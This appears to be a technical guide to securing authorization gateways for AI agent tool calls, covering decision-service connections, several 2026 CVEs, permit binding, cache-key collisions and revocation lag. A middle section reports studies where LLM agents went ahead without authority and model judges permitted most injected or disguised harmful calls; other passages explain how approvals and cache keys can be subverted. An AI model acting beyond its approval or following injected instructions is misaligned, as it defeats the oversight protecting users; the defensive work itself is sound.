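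The final version of the OpenID Foundation's *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, eds., January 2026) defines a standard format for queries to a decision service and for its answers. It describes the connection between the enforcement point and the decision service as the most sensitive one in the architecture, and requires implementers to secure it.

With TLS, the gateway must check that the server's certificate belongs to the decision service. Open Policy Agent's introductory example skips this check because its certificate is self-signed. A gateway that copied the example would accept an impostor's certificate. With a UNIX socket, the equivalent protection is to place the socket in a directory where only the decision service's account can create files.

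In the standard, a refusal has HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, and a body in which the decision is `false`. A gateway that took status 200 as permission would allow every call. A gateway should forward a call only if the decision in the body is exactly `true`.

The decision service's answer doesn't say which call it is about. A malicious proxy between the service and the component that calls it could take the "true" for a $20 refund and return it for a $499 one. TLS protects each connection separately, so it doesn't stop a proxy that ends one connection and starts another. The standard therefore lets the service sign its answers, but the signature has to cover the call as well, because a signature over "true" alone would be just as valid for the larger refund.

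The service should also authenticate the gateway. The OpenID Foundation warns that an unauthenticated caller could otherwise send many requests to discover the rules. The standard's optional search functions make this easier because they can list every user allowed to perform a given action. Gateways on the example platform don't need those functions.

A tester can point a staging gateway at an impostor decision service that has its own certificate and permits every call. The gateway should refuse to connect. The tester can then give the impostor a valid certificate and have it return status 200 with, in turn, a refusal, an empty body and the text "false". The gateway should block the call in all three cases.

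### The proxy plugin that dropped part of a path

Even an authenticated decision service returns the wrong decision if it receives the wrong input. Envoy, a network proxy, can use a plugin to pass the details of each web request to OPA before forwarding the request. In February 2026, the plugin's developers fixed CVE-2026-26205, a flaw that made the plugin misread some request paths.

According to OSV's *GHSA-9f29-v6mm-pw6w* (2026), the plugin treated each path as if it were a complete web address. If a path began with two slashes, the plugin mistook the next part for a server name and dropped it. OPA then judged a shorter path than the one the backend served. Three conditions had to apply:

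- The site arranged its protected pages in a hierarchy, so a shortened path could match a more permissive rule.
- The rules relied on `parsed_path`, the field that the plugin filled in.
- The backend tolerated extra slashes.

Suppose the refund service keeps its administrative functions under one path prefix and lets every agent use its ordinary functions. If OPA checks the path without the prefix, and the shortened path matches an ordinary function, OPA permits the request but the backend carries out the administrative function. The rule and the policy data are correct, and the decision log shows a harmless request that was reasonably permitted.

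Version 1.13.2-envoy-2 fixes the flaw. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10, according to *CVE-2026-26205 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database.

For teams that can't upgrade immediately, OSV suggests either turning on Envoy's `merge_slashes` setting, which removes extra slashes before the plugin receives the path, or writing rules that read the raw path. Merging is probably safer because the proxy cleans the path once. OSV's sample code for the raw path strips only the leading slashes, so OPA and a tolerant backend could still interpret a doubled slash later in the path differently.

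A regression test can send requests with unusual paths to a staging copy and compare the path in OPA's log with the one in the backend's log. Each request should either fail or show the same path in both logs.

### The request path that ran as policy code

The other flaw, CVE-2025-46569, was in OPA itself. A gateway that queries the Data API puts the rule's location in the request path, and OPA builds a Rego query from that path. NVD's *CVE-2025-46569 Detail* explains that before version 1.4.0, an attacker could craft a path that inserted Rego code into the query.

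The attacker could point the query at a different location, make it succeed or fail, or make it require so much computation that the service stalled. A query that succeeds or fails on demand also works as an oracle, giving the attacker yes-or-no answers about hidden data. Styra's *CVE-2025-46569* adds that the inserted code might in some circumstances send out environment variables.

The flaw affected OPA only as a standalone server, and then only in one of two situations. GitLab gives them as follows:

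- The server was open to an untrusted network, and its authorization policy didn't compare request paths exactly.
- A service that queried OPA let outsiders put unchecked text into the request path.

GitLab doesn't consider a server affected if it was deliberately set up without an authorization policy, because its callers already have broader access than the flaw would give them. Styra expected very few deployments to meet either set of conditions.

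On an agent platform, however, unchecked text could plausibly end up in the path. A gateway with a separate rule for each tool might build the path from the tool's name, which tenants or outside tool servers may choose. Having the decision service listen on `localhost` would not help, because the gateway itself would send the malicious path.

OPA 1.4.0 fixes the flaw. For older versions, Styra's workaround is an authorization policy that lists the exact paths permitted. The hardened configuration has the same effect, since it permits only one path. A gateway should still use a fixed path and put the tool's name in the request body, where OPA treats it as data. A tester can register a staging tool whose name contains punctuation and confirm that the name never appears in a request path.

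NVD shows GitHub's severity score of 7.4, while GitLab gives 9.9 on an older version of the scale. The two sets of conditions are a better guide to urgency than either score.

### Normalise each tool call once

Tool calls offer many more ways than web paths for two programs to read the same text differently:

| Part of the call | How the readings can differ | What the gateway should do |
|---|---|---|
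| Tool name | `refund` and `issue_refund` run the same tool, but a rule forbids only one of them | Replace every alias with one identifier |
| Missing argument | The rules see no amount, and the tool refunds the whole order | Fill in the tool's defaults before the decision |
| Repeated argument | The decision service reads the first amount, and the tool reads the last | Reject the call |
| Large number | Order 9007199254740993 turns into 9007199254740992 in software with limited precision | Send order numbers as text |
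| Encoded text or file path | One program decodes it, and the other doesn't | Decode it once and use the full path |

If the shop uses a Cedar forbid rule for refunds of $500 or more, a missing refund amount could disable it, just as a deleted customer record could disable the fraud rule.

The OpenID Foundation's standard advises against repeated names and against numbers that exceed the usual precision. It also tells receivers to ignore fields they don't recognise. This lets old and new versions work together, but it also means the decision service can silently ignore an argument it doesn't understand. The gateway should therefore reject any argument that isn't in the tool's schema.

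After normalising the call, the gateway must send the same object to the decision service and the tool. If the decision service checks the normalised version but the tool receives the model's original text, the two programs can again interpret the call differently.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how often disguised harmful commands get past a check that matches text. A gate that compared command strings with its rules let through 51 of 117 harmful commands disguised by methods such as relative paths, short file names and aliases. Another version, which accepted only structured requests with an operation from a fixed list and full file paths, let through 4 of 18. The sample of 18 is too small for a firm comparison, but the lower rate is what one would expect.

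A tool's name can also stay the same while its code changes. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that an approval should cover the specific code someone reviewed, identified by a hash of that code and its dependencies. Any update would then need a new review. A hash can't show that the approved code was harmless, so the paper also recommends limiting what each tool can do while it runs.

### Tie each decision to one call

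A normalised call can still change between the decision and the refund. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 fixed security advisories from Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw, three products that run agents. In 12, the approval never covered what the product executed. For example, a user approved a displayed command that had hidden arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

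Binding the decision to a hash of the call closes this gap. On the example platform, a $120 refund could work like this:

1. The gateway normalises the call and sends it to the decision service with the user's access token.
2. The service checks the token and evaluates the rules. If they permit the refund, it computes a hash of the exact call it judged.
3. It returns a signed permit that contains the hash, the name of the payment system, the policy version, an expiry time five seconds away and a random number that is valid once.
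4. The gateway forwards the call and the permit to the payment system.
5. The payment system checks the signature and expiry time, hashes the call it received and compares the two hashes.
6. In a single database transaction, it marks the random number as used and issues the refund.

If anyone changes $120 to $499 after step 2, the hashes won't match and the payment system rejects the refund. Without the single-use number, a busy agent could repeat the original refund about 10 times before the permit expired.

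Step 6 needs one transaction because a crash between two separate ones could leave a refund paid and its permit still valid. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires either a single transaction or that the recipient use up the permit before an action that is safe to repeat. *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent authorization with machine-checked proofs, uses up the permit even if the tool fails. A retry therefore needs a new permit, which is inconvenient but safe, since a refund that appears to have failed may have gone through.

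Jing found two of these weaknesses by testing a working system. The first version hashed only the description of an action, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Once the system hashed the file itself just before execution, none of the seven ran. Across the 31 cases that attacked approvals, the share of blocked changes rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. Approvals in an early version were also reusable, and making them single-use raised the share of blocked replays from 77.8% to 100%.

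All the facts behind a permit must also belong together. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket that has moved from version 7 to version 8. Approval 3 covers version 7 and is still live, while approval 4 covers version 8 but its owner has revoked it. If a service checks separately whether some approval is live and whether some approval covers the current version, both checks pass, although no live approval covers version 8. The service should instead check that a single approval meets every condition.

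A permit can still be accepted after the permission behind it has ended. If a permit lasts for time τ and every clock is within ε of the true time, the payment system could accept it up to τ + 2ε after the decision. With a five-second permit and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, that is 5.2 seconds. Speed isn't much of an obstacle, since Santos-Grueiro's monitor added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the decision step compared with a simpler authorizer.

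Many tools can't verify permits. For those tools, the gateway can compare the hashes itself just before it forwards the call. This catches changes inside the gateway, but an attacker who controls the gateway can skip the comparison. Single-use permits also can't come from the decision cache, so each refund would need a fresh decision.

Existing agent software differs in how it matches approvals to calls. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and that OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither checks again whether the approval still holds. OpenAI's Agents SDK, however, looks up a decision tied to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. A tester can pause a call in staging after approval, change one argument and let it continue. The call should fail, and so should a second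 attempt to use the original permit.

### What happened when models made the decision

Some platforms ask a language model whether a call is acceptable, and the simplest way to do this is to tell the agent to check for itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents whose instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the facts behind it still held. In 14 runs, one of those facts changed without notice, though the agent could have found this out with its ordinary tools. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 8 of the 14 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. A clear notice that the fact had changed prevented nearly all such errors by these two models, but an attacker who changes a fact won't send that notice.

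Jing compared instructions with enforcement more directly. Jing gave three models the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times: 30 normal operations, 30 openly dangerous ones, 59 disguised attacks, 20 attacks on approvals and 11 deliberate faults. Of 2,250 attempted calls to the models, 2,164 produced a readable decision. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised attacks.

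Jing also tested a system in which fixed rules, outside the model, made the decision. Its cases came from the full benchmark of 313.

| Who decides | Normal operations that didn't run | Disguised attacks permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, by prompt | 1 of 30 | 53 of 59 (89.8%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by prompt | 0 of 30 | 56 of 59 (94.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, by prompt | 0 of 30 | 59 of 59 (100%) |
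| Nobody: commands run directly | 0 of 54 | 115 of 117 (98.3%) |
| Fixed rules on command text | 0 of 54 | 51 of 117 (43.6%) |
| Full rule-based system | 0 of 54 | 36 of 117 (30.8%) |
| Full system inside a sandbox | 6 of 54 | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

Jing counts a request for approval as permission, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. This makes the models' figures look worse than they would if a person reviewed the requests, but it can't explain the whole result. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in 32.7% of its calls, or about 245 of 750. Even if all of those requests came in dangerous or disguised cases, the model would still have permitted outright about 200 of the 445 calls in those two groups.

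The decisions were also inconsistent. Even with the temperature set to zero, all five answers matched in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. An attacker can therefore retry a refused call, and the model may allow it.

The rule-based system's result also calls for caution. Most of its final improvement came from the operating-system sandbox, and the 7.7% comes from a simulation of that sandbox. When Jing ran suitable attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The rate was almost the same, but these weren't the five attacks the simulation had predicted. All the tests ran on one Windows machine, and the models were tested on fewer cases than the rules were. The comparison shows which approach did better and that the difference is large, but the exact size of the gap means little.

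### Judges that compare a call with its task

A separate model with a narrower task does better. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) gave each judge model a task description and a proposed tool call and asked whether the two were consistent. The benchmark had 1,081 samples in Chinese, with a machine-translated English version. Of these samples, 504 were harmless calls, 457 were calls that resulted from injected instructions or poisoned documents, and 120 were calls from malicious plugins.

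The table gives the results for Chinese and then English. Its middle columns leave out the plugin samples.

| Judge | Malicious calls blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8% / 94.3% | 27.5% / 29.2% | 0.5 s / 0.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% / 97.8% | 37.5% / 37.7% | 0.6 s / 0.7 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% / 95.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% | 2.0 s / 2.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% | 0.9 s / 1.2 s |
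| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% | 1.0 s / 1.1 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% | 2.8 s / 3.0 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6% / 94.7% | 6.0% / 9.7% | 2.7 s / 3.0 s |

These results are consistent with Jing's. Ge's judges checked whether calls fit the task, and a command that sends files to a stranger is easy to spot when the task is to summarise meeting notes. Malicious plugins were harder to detect because they do their declared job and also do something undeclared. GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.0% of the plugin attacks in Chinese and 94.2% in English.

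The high rates probably overstate how well the judges would do against a determined attacker. GPT-4o-mini generated the benchmark, and one person checked a tenth of the labels. When Ge wrote 30 new samples to fool the judges, GPT-4o-mini blocked 50% and two of the Qwen models blocked 63%. False claims of authority fooled them most often. Stronger models than these five might do better, but Ge didn't test them.

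If 1% of calls on the example platform were attacks, false alarms would far outnumber correct blocks. GPT-4o-mini's English results imply about 29 correct blocks a minute and about 365 mistaken ones. Ge concludes that such a judge shouldn't be the only gatekeeper.

### Let a model only add restrictions

Anyone who can influence the text that a model reads may be able to influence its verdict. On an agent platform, that includes customers, tenants and people who write web pages. The model's verdict should therefore be able to block a call that the fixed rules permit but never override their refusal, just as an agent's policy can only restrict what the owner's ceiling allows.

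With this arrangement, an attacker who fools the model can do only what the rules already allow. The attacker could still make the model block legitimate refunds, which is a reason to send doubtful calls to a person instead of refusing them outright.

The two-model judges in Ge's table need care because the second model reviews only the calls that the first one blocks, and it can lift the block. This cuts false alarms, but in the Chinese test it also lowered the share of attacks blocked from 96.5% to as little as 91.9%. Letting the second model lift a block is acceptable if the fixed rules also permit the call, because it then overrules only the first model and not the rules.

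A model can also judge better if it knows where each argument came from. The judge in *ToolFence* (2026) sees whether a value came from the user, a named tool or the agent's own model, and refuses when uncertain. A bank account number that first appeared in an incoming email would stand out. The platform has to record these origins itself, since a hijacked agent would label the account number as the user's.

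The judge's prompt and model version are part of the policy, because changing either can change which calls go through. They should be in the signed bundle or get an equivalent review. A hosted model may still change without notice, as Jing warns, so the team should regularly run each of a fixed set of cases several times.

Cost and delay are reasons to use a judge selectively. Jing's three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, which would be about $950,000 a day at 50 calls a second. A team could reserve the judge for refunds and outgoing emails and leave order lookups to the rules.

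A team can test this the same way it tests the ceiling, by replacing the judge with a program that approves everything. Calls that the rules forbid should still fail.

### One decision service per gateway or one for all

A team can build the policy engine into the gateway, run it as a separate program on the same machine, or run a central service that all 30 gateways share.

| | Inside the gateway | Separate program, same machine | Central service |
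|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | No interface to attack, but a flaw in the gateway also exposes the engine | Other programs on the machine | Every system that can reach it over the network |
| Patching | Rebuild and replace 30 gateways | Replace 30 small programs | Replace one service and its copies |
| Decisions affected in ten minutes if one is compromised | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | 30,000 |

CVE-2025-46569 affected each way of running OPA differently. Styra says programs using OPA as a library were not affected, because the flaw was in the server. A server listening only on `localhost` was vulnerable only if its own gateway passed on a malicious path. A central server was exposed to every caller on an untrusted network unless its authorization policy compared paths exactly.

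A central service is easier to patch than local copies. If replacing one local copy takes 10 minutes and the team does them one at a time, the last of the 30 stays vulnerable for five hours. Automation shortens this, but the team also needs to know which version each copy runs, because a forgotten copy could stay vulnerable for months.

For the example platform, a separate program on each gateway's machine is probably best. It limits a break-in to one gateway's traffic and keeps the interface off the network. Running it under its own account also gives some protection from a compromised gateway. Monitoring systems still need to reach it, so OPA can serve its health and performance pages on a separate port while decisions stay on `localhost`. A scan from another machine should find only that port. A daily report of the version running on each machine should list all 30 copies.

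## Cached decisions that are wrong or out of date

On the example platform, each gateway reuses its decision service's answers for up to 60 seconds.

The gateway may match a new call to a different, earlier one and apply the wrong cached decision. Preventing this depends on how the cache tells calls apart. The gateway may also keep a decision too long, so that an agent can go on using a permission that someone has withdrawn. Preventing that depends on when the cache discards decisions.

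### How two calls can share a key

A cache stores each answer under a key, a piece of text that identifies the request. For each call, the gateway builds a key from the call's details and looks for an answer stored under exactly that key. If two different calls produce the same key, the gateway can't distinguish them.

An obvious way to build a key is to join the details with a separator. Suppose the gateway joins the tool server, the tool and the user with slashes. As in r33drichards' example, a rule lets everyone use every tool on the server "utils". Dana isn't allowed to issue refunds, which are on another server, "utils/pay".

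| | Permitted call | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Server | `utils` | `utils/pay` |
| Tool | `pay/refund` | `refund` |
| User | `dana` | `dana` |
| Key joined with slashes | `utils/pay/refund/dana` | `utils/pay/refund/dana` |
| Key with lengths | `5:utils 10:pay/refund 4:dana` | `9:utils/pay 6:refund 4:dana` |

An attacker who can add a harmless tool to "utils" names it "pay/refund". When Dana's agent calls that tool, the decision service correctly permits the call and the gateway stores the permit. For the next 60 seconds, a real refund by Dana's agent matches the stored permit. The gateway doesn't send the refund to the decision service, so the service's log has no record of it.

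Hashing the key doesn't help, because identical texts have identical hashes. Deleting slashes from each field before joining them is also unsafe, since it turns a user named "da/na" into "dana".

The last row of the table solves the problem by putting each field's length in front of it. The lengths show where each field ends, so the key can be decoded in only one way and two different calls can't share it. A structured format such as JSON also works if the gateway generates it with a proper JSON library rather than joining the text itself. If the library writes the same call in two different ways, the gateway misses a stored answer and requests the decision again, which is harmless.

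### Five cache flaws in 2026

OpenFGA and SpiceDB, the two relationship engines, have their own caches. Both let an operator attach a condition (SpiceDB calls it a caveat) to a relationship, such as "Dana may refund this order if the amount is under $500". The caller supplies the amount with each request, so a cache has to treat a $20 refund and a $20,000 refund as different requests.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33729* (2026), published on 27 March, describes a flaw in OpenFGA that could give two different requests the same cache key. OpenFGA could then answer one request with the other's result. The flaw affected deployments that used conditions and had caching turned on.

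OpenFGA's developers fixed it in version 1.13.1, but less than four weeks later OSV's *CVE-2026-41131* (2026) reported another flaw with the same effect and preconditions. Version 1.14.1 fixed that one. According to the release notes quoted in an automated update notice on GitHub (2026), OpenFGA now sanitizes control characters in every input to its cache keys, including relationships, conditions and the values that callers supply. Earlier versions presumably left some inputs unsanitized.

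The third OpenFGA flaw, CVE-2026-48096, followed in June. The title of OSV's *GHSA-8396-jffm-qx4w* (2026) calls it "cache-key delimiter injection", meaning that a separator inside a field can change how the key reads, as in the "utils/pay" example. It affected the iterator caches, which hold relationships OpenFGA has read from its database, but only when an operator had turned on two particular cache settings. OSV describes the confusion as occurring within one store, an isolated set of relationships, so this flaw probably did not let a malicious tenant affect others on a platform that gave each tenant its own store.

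SpiceDB's CVE-2026-46668 involved caveats that compare nested lists, such as `[["a"], "b"]`. According to GCVE's *GHSA-MQCF-GQVG-RMHM* (2026), an attacker had to make SpiceDB check two items at once that differed only in their caveat values, when one should pass and the other should fail. SpiceDB could then grant access to both. An experimental version of the function that lists what a user can access had the same problem. The advisory doesn't explain how the two items came to share an answer. A key that dropped the inner brackets would have this effect, because it would be the same for `[["a"], "b"]` and `["a", "b"]`.

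The last flaw, CVE-2026-55866, depended on timing. In the example in GitLab's *CVE-2026-55866* (2026), a user counts as a document's reader only if the caller supplies the number 42. SpiceDB should answer that the permission is conditional if the caller supplies no number, and refuse if the caller supplies 41. But if another request was listing the user's documents at the same moment and supplied values for the caveat, SpiceDB could answer both checks with an unconditional yes. Even a gateway that correctly treats "conditional" as a refusal would have let these calls through.

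| Flaw | Preconditions | Cause | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA CVE-2026-33729 | Conditions in use, caching on | Two requests share a key | 5.8, medium (CVSS 4.0) | 1.13.1 |
| OpenFGA CVE-2026-41131 | Conditions in use, caching on | Two requests share a key | 5.0, medium (CVSS 3.1) | 1.14.1 |
| OpenFGA CVE-2026-48096 | Shared iterator cache and list-objects iterator cache both on | A separator inside a field gives two requests the same key | 5.0, medium (CVSS 3.1) | 1.16.0 |
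| SpiceDB CVE-2026-46668 | Caveat on a nested list, plus bulk checks or the experimental listing function | An answer serves a request with different caveat values | 2.3, low (CVSS 4.0) | 1.52.0 |
| SpiceDB CVE-2026-55866 | Permission that combines relations, one of them with a caveat; listing requests with caveat values at the same time as checks; result cache on | A conditional answer turns into an unconditional one | 3.7, low (CVSS 3.1) | 1.54.0 |

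Teams that can't upgrade can work around the nested-list flaw by turning off the experimental function and rewriting the caveat to avoid a list of lists. For the timing flaw, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51121* (2026) recommends disabling SpiceDB's result cache. The OpenFGA flaws all require caching, so turning it off should also prevent them.

### What the severity scores mean for an agent platform

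CVSS, the scoring system in the table, rates flaws from 0 to 10. All five scores are low or medium, mainly because each flaw needs an unusual combination of features. Scores from different versions aren't comparable. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46668* (2026) gives the nested-list flaw a score of 3.1 under the older version, while the flaw scores 2.3 under the newer one.

The scores also depend on judgements about which assessors can differ. The 5.8 for the first OpenFGA flaw is based on the assumption that it does no harm to OpenFGA itself but serious harm to the systems that rely on it. The 5.0 for the second is based on only minor harm, although OSV describes the two flaws in nearly the same words. For the third, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-48096* (2026) lists two assessments. GitHub rates the attack as difficult and assumes the attacker needs an account, while NVD rates it as easy and assumes no account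 is needed, yet their scores differ by only 0.3.

There is no sign that anyone has exploited these flaws, but the evidence is thin. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48096* (2026) includes a June assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which found no exploitation of the third OpenFGA flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2026-46668* (2026) includes the same finding for SpiceDB's nested-list flaw. The advisories for the other three don't mention any attacks. Exploitation could also be hard to notice, because a wrongly reused permit looks much like any other.

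An agent platform is probably more exposed than these scores indicate. A hijacked agent can choose its call arguments, which may become part of the cache key, and a busy one can try 7,200 combinations an hour. Agents also make calls in parallel, which the timing flaw requires. A team that uses conditions to limit amounts should treat these upgrades as urgent whatever the score.

### What a safe key contains

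An unambiguous key can still cause mistakes if it leaves something out. It has to include everything that could change the answer:

| Input | What can happen if the key omits it |
|---|---|
| Tenant | Order 7 at one shop gets the answer for order 7 at another |
| User and every agent in the delegation chain | An agent with few permissions gets the answer for one with many |
| Server, tool and object | A permit to read an order covers refunding it |
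| Arguments and condition values | A permit for $20 covers $20,000 |
| Version of the rules and policy data | The gateway applies a rule that the policy team has replaced |

The easiest way to build a correct cache key is to include the whole normalised call, the tenant, the user and agents, and the policy version. If a developer later adds a quantity argument to the refund tool, the key includes it automatically. But a detail that changes with every call, such as a request number, makes every key unique and the cache useless. The gateway can leave such a detail out of the key if no rule can read it.

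Every part of the system also has to compare values in the same way. NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in its packages, lists a later OpenFGA flaw unrelated to caching. When OpenFGA stored its relationships in a MySQL database, the database could treat `user:Alice` and `user:alice` as the same user. Even if the cache key distinguished them, the engine would still have given both the same answer. Version 1.18.0 fixes this.

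Some inputs can't go into a key, because the gateway doesn't know them or because they change all the time:

- A rule forbids refunds after 18:00. A permit that the gateway stores at 17:59:30 works until 18:00:30.
- An OPA rule uses `http.send` to ask another system who owns an order. The gateway never sees the reply, so it can't tell when the owner changes.
- A rule limits each session to $1,000 in refunds. If the gateway stores the permit for one $499 refund, a busy agent can repeat that refund for a minute and go far over the limit.

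The gateway shouldn't cache answers that depend on such rules. It can't identify these answers from the call, so the decision service has to mark each answer as reusable or not, and the gateway should treat an unmarked answer as not reusable. The gateway also shouldn't cache a language model's verdict, because it would then keep applying a mistaken permit for a minute.

### Who can write to the cache

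An attacker who can write to a cache can change a stored decision without needing a key collision. This risk depends mostly on where the cache is. If each gateway on the example platform keeps its cache in its own memory, the cache adds very little risk, because an attacker has to compromise the gateway to change an entry, and a compromised gateway can skip the check anyway.

Some teams instead put a single cache server behind all their gateways, so that each gateway can reuse answers the others obtained. On the example platform, an attacker with the cache server's password or a network route to it could plant a false permit that would cover matching calls at all 30 gateways. A team that needs a shared cache could have each decision service sign its answers, including the cache key and expiry time, and have the gateways check the signature. If the decision service runs on the same machine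 as the gateway, checking the signature might take longer than asking for a new decision.

### A removed user and a new document

A correct answer can also become outdated. How much harm this does depends on what has happened since the permission changed. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe a particularly harmful case that they call the "new enemy" problem. It takes two steps:

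1. At 10:00:00, Alice removes Bob from a folder of supplier contracts.
2. At 10:00:05, Charlie saves a new contract in the folder.

At 10:00:08, Bob's agent asks for the new contract. If the decision service uses a copy of the permissions from 9:59:58, which still lists Bob for the folder, his agent gets the contract. The delay matters less for the older contracts, because Bob could have read them a few minutes earlier. But he was never supposed to see the new one, and Charlie may have saved it there only because Bob no longer had access.

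Always using the latest permissions would prevent this, but Google's permissions are spread over data centres around the world, and checking with a distant one takes time. Zanzibar instead uses a token called a zookie, which records a point in time:

1. When Charlie is about to save the contract, his application asks Zanzibar whether he may. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a zookie with the time of that check.
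2. The application saves the zookie with the contract, in a single write.
3. When Bob's agent asks for the contract, the application sends the zookie with its query. Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the zookie.

In terms of time, the removal comes before the zookie, and the check uses permissions from the time of the zookie or later:

T(removal) < T(zookie) ≤ T(check)

The check therefore takes Bob's removal into account. This works because Spanner, the underlying database, gives each permission change a timestamp that reflects the true order of events, even when changes happen in different data centres.

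Zookies add little delay because most content isn't new. Pang and colleagues found that checks with zookies more than 10 seconds old were about 100 times as common as checks with newer ones. Zanzibar could usually answer checks with older zookies from a nearby copy, and the median time for these checks peaked at about 3 milliseconds over a week.

Zanzibar also caches answers, and it includes the timestamp of the permissions it used in the cache key, so a cached answer can't be reused for a request that needs permissions from a different time. Timestamps accurate to the microsecond would make almost every key unique, so Zanzibar rounds them up to a coarser step, such as one or ten seconds. All servers handling a request also use the same version of the configuration, so that an answer doesn't mix old and new rules.

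The example platform could do the same with its numbered policy versions. When an application saves a document, it records the latest version number from the policy store. When an agent asks for the document, the gateway sends that number with its query, and a decision service with an older bundle must fetch a newer one before it answers. The gateway must make the same comparison before it reuses a cached answer.

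This is weaker than Zanzibar's method because a change on the example platform has to pass through the build pipeline. If Bob's removal is still in the pipeline when Charlie saves the contract, the application records a version in which Bob still has access. The pipeline could prevent this by assigning the version number when someone requests the removal, before it builds the bundle.

This protection works only if applications store the tokens and send them back. An application that doesn't can still show Bob the contract, even if its engine is based on Zanzibar.

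### How long a withdrawn permission lasts

Zookies protect new content, but a refund has no document to store one with. For refunds, a team needs to know the revocation lag, which is the time between withdrawing a permission and the last call that succeeds with it.

Suppose the platform publishes a bundle at 10:00:00 that removes Dana from the refunds group. In the worst case, a decision service has just polled and keeps its old bundle for another 20 seconds. Just before 10:00:20, Dana's agent makes a call, the service permits it, and the gateway stores the permit for 60 seconds. The last call succeeds just before 10:01:20. During this 80-second lag, a busy agent can make 160 calls.

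Putting the policy version in the cache key reduces this to 20 seconds, or 40 calls. Once the decision service activates the new bundle, the gateway finds no cached answers under the new version number and has to query the service. But the gateway must receive the new version number immediately. If it receives the number only with the service's answers, it will keep using old permits and never send the query that would reveal the change. The decision service should therefore notify the gateway whenever it activates a bundle, which is easy when the two run on the same machine.

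The lag is longer if Dana's group membership is in her access token. The token is valid for 300 seconds, and removing her from the group doesn't change a token already issued. If the gateway caches a permit just before the token expires and reuses it without checking the token again, the last call can succeed 360 seconds after the removal, which allows 720 calls. Including the policy version in the cache key doesn't shorten this lag, because the outdated membership is in the token, not the bundle.

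| Where the permission is | How the gateway caches answers | Worst lag | Calls by a busy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy data | For 60 seconds | 80 seconds | 160 |
| Policy data | For 60 seconds, with the policy version in the key | 20 seconds | 40 |
| Policy data | Not at all | 20 seconds | 40 |
| Access token | For 60 seconds, even if the token expires | 360 seconds | 720 |
| Access token | For 60 seconds or until the token expires, whichever is sooner | 300 seconds | 600 |

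Single-use permits, which never come from the cache, add as much as 5.2 seconds to the 20-second lag, so refunds made with them can lag by about 25 seconds.

These are upper limits, and a precise cache key makes some of them hard to reach. If the key includes the order number and the amount, the stored permit covers only that refund. After 10:00:20, Dana's agent could repeat calls whose permits the gateway had already stored, but the gateway would send a refund on a new order to the decision service, which would refuse it. The full 80 seconds matters more for calls that are worth repeating. "List today's orders" is the same request every time, but its results keep changing, so Dana could see orders that arrived after she lost access.

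Three common mistakes make the real lag longer than the calculated one:

- The cache restarts the 60 seconds every time it uses an entry. Many caching libraries offer this option because it keeps popular entries available. An agent that makes the same call twice a second would then keep its permit alive indefinitely.
- Several caches add up. If the decision service also reuses partial answers for 30 seconds and neither cache takes account of the policy version, the lag grows from 80 seconds to 110.
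- The team starts counting at publication. If a manager removes Dana at 9:55 and the pipeline takes five minutes to build the bundle, the lag is 380 seconds, most of it in the pipeline.

The most effective improvement for the example platform is to take group membership from policy data instead of the token. This reduces the lag from as much as 360 seconds to 20 if the policy version is in the cache key. Polling every 5 seconds instead of every 20 would reduce the lag further, to 5 seconds, or 10 calls. The 30 services would then make 6 requests a second between them instead of 1.5, but most would get the short reply that nothing has changed.

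### Whether to cache at all

The reason to cache a decision is to save time, so the first thing to measure is how long a decision takes. In the June 2026 paper on the five-plane architecture, Tallam reports timings for a test version of its policy engine. It evaluated a policy of 32 clauses 20,000 times, for delegation chains of different lengths:

| Length of the chain | Mean time | 99th percentile |
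|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 µs | 13.7 µs |
| 2 | 8.7 µs | 10.4 µs |
| 4 | 4.9 µs | 6.4 µs |
| 8 | 7.8 µs | 9.5 µs |
| 16 | 15.4 µs | 18.4 µs |

The paper's abstract gives the time as "single-digit microseconds", which is true of only three of the five rows. Oddly, a chain of one also took more than twice as long as a chain of four. The program may still have been warming up, or the differences may be noise, so the individual figures don't mean much. But they are all tiny. At 15.4 microseconds each, the example platform's 50 decisions a second would take less than a thousandth of one processor's time.

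These timings cover only rule evaluation. Tallam simulated the agent and the systems that enforce decisions, and warns that enforcing decisions on data is the overhead to watch in a full system. A real decision also involves sending the query, reading the reply and sometimes fetching facts, and real policies may have thousands of clauses instead of 32. Still, Tallam allows each agent action between 100 milliseconds and several seconds, so decisions could take a hundred times longer than in the test without causing a noticeable delay.

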